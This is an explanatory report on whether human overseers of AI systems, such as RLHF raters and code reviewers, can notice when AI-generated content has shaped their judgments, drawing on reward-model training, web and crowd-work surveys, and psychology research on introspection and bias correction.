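# Can Human Overseers Tell When Synthetic Content Has Shaped Their Judgments?

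## Human oversight of AI and the routes by which synthetic content reaches it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the use of people's judgments to train, test, approve and correct AI systems. An overseer is anyone who makes these judgments, such as a paid worker who scores chatbot answers, an engineer who checks an AI agent's code, or a manager who approves a payment before an agent makes it. Developers rely on such judgments because much of what they want from an AI system, such as tact or sound advice, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy for a person to recognise.

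Overseers now encounter synthetic content, which is text, images, audio and video that AI systems generated or substantially rewrote. They see it both while making judgments and weeks beforehand. If it shifts their judgments without their noticing, the shift passes into the systems they oversee. Whether they can notice is a question about memory and self-knowledge as much as about AI, and psychologists studied versions of it long before chatbots existed.

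### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known form of oversight is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model only continues the text it receives. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

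Human judgment enters at the second step. A rater (an overseer who scores or compares AI outputs, usually for pay) reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. An early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered eight grades of preference, but training used only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. Ordinary users do similar work unpaid when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they like. Some companies train on those choices, and others use them only to compare models. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because it is judged only against the other one.

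Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Let answer A have score a and answer B have score b. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Training works in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and looking for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. The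 formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a rater who picked A because it was accurate supplies the same data as one who picked A because its main claim sounded familiar.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They think this is a reasonable approximation when one answer is plainly better than the other. But they argue that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. A phrase from an AI-written article, or an AI's opinion shown next to the item, could be one of those considerations.

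Human overseers do more than compare answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of its data workers, who also evaluate outputs against a broad range of criteria and deliberately attack models to find weaknesses. Other overseers review an agent's finished work, such as a code change or a research summary, or approve and refuse the actions it proposes. Their verdicts may never reach a reward model, but they determine what a system is allowed to do. Developers also use AI systems as raters, and according to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. It is therefore hard to say how much a current model's behaviour depends on human raters.

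### Four routes of exposure

The most direct route is the item being judged. Raters in RLHF knowingly read synthetic content as part of their job, and some influence is legitimate, since a good argument ought to raise the rating. The problem is when features other than quality affect the rating. Lambert lists several that teams have to watch for in preference data: length, formatting habits, flattery of the user's beliefs, and the disproportionate influence of an answer's opening words. Reviewers of agents' work face a further difficulty, because the agent's own summary is often the first account they read of what the agent did.

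A second route is an AI suggestion shown in the interface while the person is judging. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had crowd workers label texts by topic. One group saw only the text, while others also saw labels from a language model, in one version as a plain line headed "Suggested tags:". Comparing the groups shows how far the suggestions move the labels, which can't be determined from a single worker's answers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on privacy in AI agents, had raters submit labels, a preference and a written explanation before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses. They could then revise what they had submitted. This keeps the AI's view out of the first judgment but not the revised one, and keeping both versions shows what changed. AI assistance of some kind is common enough that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, addressed the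 use of language models in its guideline for human annotators.

The third route is everyday exposure. A rater might read an AI-written page of health advice in March and compare two chatbot answers on the same subject in May. Only the rater's memory connects the two events, and the page probably carried no label identifying it as AI-written. Search engines and chatbots add to this exposure. In a February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*).

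The last route is AI-generated work presented as a person's own. Overseers rely on one another's work. For example, a project lead settles disputes by reading raters' written reasons, a new rater studies old examples, and an engineer takes a majority vote. If some of those workers had a chatbot do the task, the overseer reads AI text attributed to a person, and several seemingly independent opinions may have a single source.

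In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model's labels blend in with those of human annotators. They replaced one person at a time in each group with a model and checked whether the group's level of agreement changed. The change was small enough to count as statistical equivalence for film ratings. They could not establish equivalence for ratings of political claims, but this does not show that the model would stand out.

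### How much of the web AI systems write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate so far of how much of the web contains AI text. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to August 2026, and ran them through AI detectors, programs that infer from the wording whether a model wrote a text. They estimated the detectors' false alarm rate from pages that predate 2022, when capable models had written almost nothing online, and the miss rate from benchmark texts of known origin, then corrected for both. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 32.8% among pages solely in English. The overall share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January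 2025.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors but put the share of English pages in July 2026 at 10%, about a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Bestvater and colleagues report the raw share of flagged pages without correcting for misses, but this explains only part of the gap. Even at 66%, the lowest hit rate that Visokay and colleagues measured for this detector on English text, the correction would raise 10% only to about 15%. The two groups also seem to have used different thresholds for flagging a page. On English pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them written by humans, the detector flagged about 1% in one study and 4.5% in the other. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their narrow interval therefore reflects the uncertainty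 within one method but little of the uncertainty from the choice of method.

Newer pages are more often synthetic. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the date of their first capture and classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and these are not a random subset, according to Pew Research Center's methodology notes. The two samples also cover different periods, and both detectors come from the same company, Pangram.

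Someone who keeps to major sites also meets less synthetic text than the averages suggest. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages are synthetic on the most heavily linked sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked and about 6% on US government and university domains. But the archive leaves out most social media, and none of these studies measured short posts, comments or reviews. For an overseer who reads English, a fair estimate is that between a tenth and a third of the open web is synthetic. Chatbot conversations add to this exposure. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of US adults use chatbots, 24% daily.

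### How often crowd workers use AI

Crowd workers take small paid tasks through online platforms, and early RLHF depended on them. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic mainly used US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for its 2022 work on RLHF, and later hired others through Upwork. AI companies now buy much of this labour from specialist vendors. Outsiders can rarely study these vendors' workforces, so the available figures come from academic surveys.

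For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, in July and August 2025. They logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted in text from outside, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on MTurk.

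Both numbers are uncertain. Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm any case, and their test also catches people who draft answers in a separate editor. Four suspected cases among 50 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, so a few coordinated operators may account for part of the 83.7%. Xu and Malkin cite two earlier estimates that fall between their own. One, based on a classifier and keystroke logs, was that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI on a summarising task. In the other, 34% of online participants reported using AI. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's own Prolific groups admitted using it.

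*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had seen responses they took to be AI-written. This count gives little indication of how many such responses went unnoticed. The researchers' methods of detection were also questionable. Nearly two thirds of the 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six (a difference that was not statistically significant). Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment.

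All of these figures concern written answers. The methods above would mostly miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and then clicks "A", because the rater pastes nothing into the form. This practice may be rarer, since using a chatbot saves less typing in that kind of task.

### Four questions inside one

Suppose a rater compares two answers about insomnia and prefers the one that recommends a certain supplement. A month earlier, she read an AI-written article claiming that the supplement helps. Asking whether she can tell that synthetic content shaped her choice combines four different questions.

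The question *Was this item synthetic?* concerns the origin of something in front of her. She already knows the origin of the two answers, but she may never have wondered about the article's. How accurately people guess an item's origin is a research subject of its own.

Answering *Where did I get this idea?* is a memory task. She may remember the claim about the supplement clearly but forget the article it came from, or mistakenly credit it to her doctor.

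Whether the article changed her judgment depends on what she would have chosen had she never read it. Remembering the article is not enough to tell, because she might have chosen the same answer anyway.

To undo the article's effect on her judgment, she would have to know its direction and rough size. Even if she were sure that the article had swayed her, she could correct too little or too much.

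Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. An overseer who sees a label reading "AI-generated" can answer the first question but still has to answer the other three. Conversely, a rater who looks the supplement up in a medical reference may reach a sound judgment without ever identifying the article, its author or its effect on her. Which question is hard also depends on the route. The origin of the item under judgment is clear, but its effect is hard to see. With something read months ago, even the origin may be impossible to determine.

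There are three competing views on whether overseers can answer these questions, and most of the research behind them predates generative AI. The first is that people cannot observe what shaped their judgments, and that the explanations they give are plausible guesses. The second is that people often do know how they decided, at least when the process was deliberate and someone asks soon afterwards in the right way. The third is that oversight does not need such self-knowledge, because researchers can measure influence by showing synthetic content to some overseers but not others and comparing their judgments.

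## The view that people cannot observe what shaped their judgments

People who hold this view think an overseer can usually give a reason for her verdict, but that she infers the reason rather than observing how she reached the verdict. In their account, she knows what she decided, asks herself what would normally lead someone to decide that way, and sincerely reports the answer as her own reason. If synthetic content moved her judgment in a way that doesn't resemble a sensible reason, her explanation will leave it out.

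### Explanations from plausible theories

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the classic statement of this view, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. People instead explain a judgment by applying a causal theory, which is a belief about what sort of thing produces what sort of response. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only be drawing on the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the company. Her explanation may well be correct, but a stranger could have used the same idea to guess it.

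In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that knit and weave seem like reasons to prefer a pair of stockings, while its position on a table does not. They conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, but those people would have had to notice the effect and keep quiet about it.

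Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is closer to the situation of an overseer who read something earlier. They had 81 students memorise word pairs and then name the first example that came to mind in various categories. The pair "ocean-moon", for instance, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that there had probably been an effect, but these reports bore little relation to the actual influence. For some answers nobody reported any influence, and for others the number of students who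 reported it was more than twice the number probably affected.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1973 study of persuasion by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high school students' opinions on busing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups that shared their view, plus one student whom the researchers had prepared to argue against it. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, warning that they would check the answers. The former supporters recalled, on average, that they had been against busing all along, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their position. Students in a control group remembered their original opinions accurately. This result is more troubling for oversight than the stocking study, because the obvious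 way to notice a shift in one's opinion is to compare it with one's earlier opinion.

To test whether people really observe what shaped their judgments, Nisbett and Wilson asked whether they explain those judgments better than outsiders do. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would affect someone. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. On the other three qualities, the outsiders did about as badly as the readers, whose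 correlation was −0.31 for liking and close to zero for the other two.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same common-sense theories, which happen to be right about intelligence. The correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares averages for only five details, and with five points even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. Nisbett and Wilson also chose experimental situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions of what would influence people were mostly wrong too.

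Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people's explanations should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, there are few plausible rivals, and the question comes soon afterwards. Trained professionals such as stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say with some accuracy how they weighed different kinds of information, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to the formal rules they had learned. Similarly, a rater with written guidelines may correctly report that she marked an answer down for an unsupported claim, because the guidelines require it. But the guidelines don't cover the article about supplements that she read a month ago, so they wouldn't help her report its influence.

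### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stockings experiment shows an error only across the group, because any single shopper who cited the knit might have been right about her own choice. Experiments on choice blindness can show that an individual is mistaken. Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that the choice they are asked to explain is not the one they made.

In the original study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in a later interview were included.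 Even people who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces noticed at most 27% at the time.

Some of the explanations cited features that only the wrong photograph had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the original face, which suggests that people sometimes retained their original reasons. One explanation mentioned a woman's smile, for example, although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. But independent judges found explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Using computer analysis, they found very few differences in wording between the two kinds of explanation. This is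 a problem for a project lead who settles disputes by reading raters' written reasons, because a fluent and specific reason is weak evidence that it influenced the choice.

People also overestimate their ability to notice such swaps. In the 2005 study, Johansson and colleagues described the card trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had missed every swap, and 84% of them said they would have noticed the switch.

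People might keep better track of opinions they care about than of a preference between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people recruited in a park. The participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One group rated general principles, and the other rated statements about current controversies in Sweden, such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came off the form, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. The experimenter then asked the participant to read those statements aloud and explain the ratings.

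Participants caught 44% of the reversals of principles and 50% of the reversals of current issues, including those they reported only afterwards. 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but even at the ends of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

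Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, and a more recent experiment tested for it in people comparing AI answers. The effect shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they invent their explanations of real choices. The participants also had no reason to be suspicious, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. An overseer checking for a specific kind of tampering should therefore do much better than these figures suggest, but most rating work is closer to the relaxed conditions of the experiment.

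### Experience and the estate agents

Professional experience may not help people recognise what shaped their judgments. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and estimate its value, after giving them information that included a listing price. The researchers varied this price, and both groups' estimates followed it. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, says the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average and anchored as heavily as the students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

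A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, again found strong anchoring among agents, with an anchoring index of 67%. As that index is usually defined, raising the listing price by $10,000 would raise the agents' average estimate by about $6,700.

Following a listing price is not always a mistake, because the price carries some information about the seller's view of the property and its market value. The agents' denial that the price influenced them is more revealing than the influence itself. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this denial, since agents learn that a valuation should depend on the property and use that idea, which leaves out the listing price, to explain their own valuations. But some agents may have known about the influence and denied it to protect their professional reputation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these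 explanations.

The same could happen in AI oversight when a senior engineer reviews code after seeing an AI-generated quality score. Her experience helps her find bugs, but it also helps her give plausible reasons for her verdict, whether or not the score influenced it. Requarth similarly argues that scientists who take AI feedback on their drafts may reject every bad suggestion and still not notice that their sense of the problem has changed. Requarth notes, however, that nobody has yet tracked scientists over time as they use AI in their own field, so this claim is still an inference from other groups.

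### Four conditions for correcting a judgment

In 1994, Wilson and Brekke extended the argument from explaining judgments to correcting them. They called the problem mental contamination. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a later chapter updating their work, defines this as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that results in unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour. The chapter gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American attorney. She finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race influenced her. He may really have been arrogant, or prejudice may have produced her impression, and it would feel much the same to her either way.

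Wilson and Brekke argued that a person can remove an influence on her judgment only if she is aware of the unwanted process, is motivated to correct for it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her response.

The experiments above mostly concern people's failure to notice what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson add that some biases would hardly exist if people noticed them. A shopper who knew that an item's position was affecting her choice would try to discount it. The biases that remain in people's judgments are therefore disproportionately the ones they don't notice.

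**Motivation.** A person who knows about an influence may not want to correct for it. A rater who believes that an article taught her something true has no wish to undo its effect, and one who is paid a fixed sum per comparison has a reason not to spend time on the question. Motivation can also disappear easily, as happened by accident in an experiment reported in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998). Students at Ohio State University read a speech by an official who had either praised them or compared them unfavourably with students at the rival University of Michigan. Some were told not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their opinion of his proposal. Partway through the study, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State's previously undefeated team. Students who took part after the defeat, whom the researchers analysed separately,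 reported making less effort to set their feelings aside, and the instruction had no effect on them.

People who know about an influence and want to remove it can still correct by the wrong amount. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993) showed this with an experiment on priming, in which exposure to an idea affects a later judgment. Students classified tones as high or low and wrote down words that accompanied them. For some students the words included synonyms of "friendly" and "helpful", and for others synonyms of "dishonourable". Half of the students then answered a few questions about the tone task, which reminded them of the words. Finally, all the students heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gives a struggling friend the questions for an exam, an act that could seem either kind or dishonest.

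| Average liking for Thomas (1 to 9, higher is better) | After positive words | After negative words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Students' ratings of Thomas moved towards the words they had seen if they got no reminder, and away from them if they did. Among the reminded students, those who had seen the negative words rated him most likeable. Strack and colleagues suggest that the reminded students tried to compensate and overdid it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal, each group had only about 20 people, and the reversal did not appear in the students' own written descriptions of Thomas. The experiment shows that overcorrection can happen, but it gives little idea of how often it does.

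Other studies of the time gave mixed results. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias sometimes eliminated it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing.

Petty and Wegener's flexible correction model offers one explanation for this variety. According to the model, people correct for the bias they believe they have, using a personal theory of its strength and direction. The result depends on how accurate that theory is. Someone who overestimates the bias will overcorrect, someone who mistakes its direction will make it worse, and someone who corrects for a bias she doesn't have will create one.

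Petty and colleagues found evidence for this last possibility in their experiment with the likeable and dislikeable speakers. Some of the 56 students had reason to read the speech carefully, because it proposed a compulsory exam for final-year students that might take effect the following year. Careful readers who were not told to correct for the speaker's influence rated the proposal nearly the same for both speakers (9.00 for the likeable one and 8.43 for the other, on a scale from −16 to 16). Those told to disregard their feelings about the speaker favoured the proposal more if it came from the dislikeable one. The groups averaged only seven students, so the size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Raters who have heard that AI writing is unduly persuasive might overcorrect in the same way, marking down every answer that sounds like AI, including answers that had not swayed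 them.

Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways of correcting a judgment. A person can set aside the suspect information and judge again from what is left, or keep her original impression and adjust her answer by a guessed amount. Judging again is safer, but it requires information that the influence has not affected. A rater can check a medical claim in a reference book, but when she judges which of two replies sounds kinder, she may have little to go on besides her impression.

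### A rater goes through the four steps

In the earlier example, a rater compares two answers about insomnia after reading an AI-written article in favour of a supplement. Answer A recommends the supplement, and answer B recommends regular sleeping hours. If she would have given A 5 points out of 10 and B 6 without the article, and the article adds 2 points to A, she scores A at 7 and B at 6 and prefers A.

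If she never connects the article with her rating, A wins and the correction process doesn't begin. If she remembers the article, she may decide that reading about a subject is a good way to form an opinion, and A still wins. She has no reason to correct for the article unless she recognises that it was a poor source.

Suppose she does want to correct. The right correction is to take 2 points away from A, but she can't see that number because she experiences only that A seems like a 7. If she takes away half a point, A still wins by 6.5 to 6. If she takes away 4, B wins by 6 to 3, which is the right choice but an exaggerated margin. If she believes the article put her off supplements and adds a point to A, the error grows.

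Overcorrection was harmless here only because B was the better answer. If A had deserved a 7, the article would have raised it to 9, and she would have lowered it by 4 points to 5, behind B. Her attempt to be fair would have led her to pick the wrong answer, when she would have picked the right one without the correction.

More generally, let d be the number of points the article adds to A and c the number she subtracts to correct for it. The remaining error, d − c, changes her choice only if it favors the worse answer and is larger than the real gap between the two. Imperfect correction is therefore more likely to change her choice when the answers are close in quality.

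Finally, she has to act on her correction. Even after she subtracts 2 points from A's score, A may still seem better, and she has to choose B anyway. Looking up the supplement would be more reliable, because she could then score A again without estimating how much the article had affected her score.

### Objections to the 1977 argument

Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined a mental process. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know plenty of mental content, such as their sensations, plans and focus of attention, and denied only that people can observe the processes that produce a judgment. But content and process are hard to separate. In a 1931 experiment by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One participant, a psychology professor, said that the solution of swinging a cord came to him with an image of monkeys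 swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson treated the image as an intermediate result, not as the process itself. If they would not accept any report as a report of a process, their claim is impossible to refute. The psychologist Peter White, quoted in a 2006 paper by Johansson and colleagues, called the original proposal "at present untestable" for reasons like this. Other critics thought the statistical tests used on the job-application data were inappropriate. They reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes.

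Johansson and colleagues answered that choice blindness avoids part of the difficulty, because researchers don't need to define a process to see that a person is giving reasons for a choice she did not make. This is a fair reply about invented explanations, but it leaves open how much people know about the choices they did make.

The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings experiment. In its account, introspection is supposed to reveal how a shopper decided, including what she considered and compared. The position of the stockings influenced that process but was not part of it, so on this view her not knowing about the influence does not count against introspection. This distinction may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it is little help to an overseer, who needs to know whether something she read caused her verdict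 to change. She could describe her deliberation perfectly and still not know why one consideration carried so much weight.

In his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson accepted that he and Nisbett had taken their 1977 argument too far. He still held that people must infer the causes of responses that arise from unconscious processing, much as an outsider would. But he conceded that when conscious thought produces a response, people can have privileged access to its cause. Defenders of the view can accept this and still argue that the most worrying effects of synthetic content, such as a claim seeming true because it is familiar, are unconscious. But they can then no longer dismiss every explanation an overseer gives. Someone who deliberately worked through a checklist may know how she reached her verdict, and Morris and colleagues have since found evidence that people often know how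 they weighed their options.

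## The view that people often know how they decided

Defenders of introspection can accept that people sometimes invent reasons. They claim that someone who compares options on features she can see usually knows which features influenced her choice and roughly how much. Much rating work fits this description, since a rater weighs qualities such as accuracy, clarity and tone before she picks an answer.

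They also object that the early research, in the 1970s and 1980s, assumed that everyone decides by weighing all the features and adding up the results. Someone who looked only at the price, and said so, could seem mistaken because the researchers had fitted the wrong model to her choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, allowed for simpler methods and found that only 40% of their participants had weighed and added up all the features.

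### Checking reports against a hundred choices

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three, participants made 100 choices between two options, with a table comparing them on nine attributes. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it afterwards.

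The researchers then estimated from the choices how much each attribute had counted. In the full method, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's standing on one attribute and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Someone who repeatedly gives up a lot of space for a slightly quieter street must put more weight on traffic than on size. The researchers looked for the weights that best explained all 100 choices, much as the training of a reward model looks for scores that fit raters' choices. They also fitted five simpler methods, built from three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much.

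Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding everyone who relied on a single attribute lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

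People knew less about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. So when a rater says that accuracy mattered most to her, that deserves more trust than her claim that she weighed accuracy against tone rather than letting accuracy alone decide.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right, but they expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three of them gave. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

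### Deciders and observers

People can report accurately how they made a choice without introspecting. Someone might remember that she kept picking quiet homes and conclude that quiet mattered to her, as a friend watching her could. To test this, Morris and colleagues recruited 600 observers, of whom 421 passed the quality checks, and paired each with an earlier participant, the decider. The observer clicked through all of the decider's choices one by one and answered the same questions about how the decider had chosen. Observers, unlike deciders, earned a bonus for accuracy. This is a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, who had to guess without seeing the job application.

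The deciders still did better than the observers, whose correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 for films (about 0.32). Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method. A stranger can evidently work out a good deal about someone's priorities by watching her choose a home a hundred times, but the decider knows more.

That extra knowledge might come from her past rather than from introspection. She may know from earlier moves that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their decider in traits such as age and background had no advantage. Morris and colleagues consider introspection the most plausible explanation, though they say their data do not rule out the alternatives.

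People's accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how introspective people rated themselves. A developer who wanted self-aware raters could not identify them by asking and would have to compare each rater's stated criteria with their actual choices.

### Less favourable results

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, report lower figures. Their participants made 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes, and then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much each had counted. The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.48 to 0.54 for homes, jobs, romantic partners and colleges, and 0.39 for songs. Participants still rated their confidence in these reports at around 80 out of 100.

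Cash and Oppenheimer calculated these correlations for one attribute at a time, to test whether people who gave it more weight than others also said they did. Morris and colleagues instead compared the nine weights within each person. Correlations within each person will be high if nearly everyone cares more about price than about garden size and says so, even if nobody knows how their own weights differ from the average. The observers in the other experiment partly control for this, because they also know what most people want.

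Cash and Oppenheimer's measure also has a low ceiling, since even simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Real participants scored lower, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four simulated domains, homes. The gap was clearer on another measure, with real people's stated and fitted weights implying different choices 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated people.

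*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports a larger shortfall in an earlier set of studies on choosing a high school. Average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, while simulated people with perfect self-knowledge reached just under 0.8. Parents of teenagers, who had presumably thought about schools more than most people, did no better than a general sample.

Cash and Oppenheimer worry that making a hundred or more choices tires people and pushes them towards simple strategies, which would be easier to report. But Morris and colleagues' simulations indicated that they needed that many choices to measure each person's weights accurately. In a recent undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that had counted most, barely above the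 11% expected from guessing. Twenty-seven choices may often have been too few to identify the right attribute, which is a reason to give this much bleaker result little credence.

People probably know a good deal about their criteria, and 0.80 is probably near the top of what to expect. Both groups of researchers gave people tables that listed every attribute. An AI answer does not come with a table of its accuracy and warmth, and Morris and colleagues think people may find it harder to notice the influence of less explicit attributes.

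### Learning to notice more

In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) proposes that people miss many of their own mental processes because they aren't paying attention to them. In a famous experiment, people busy with another task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene for the same reason. Some processes, such as the early stages of vision, can probably never be noticed. But others, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, might become noticeable if people attended to them. If so, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson documented would be partly failures of attention, and training could reduce them.

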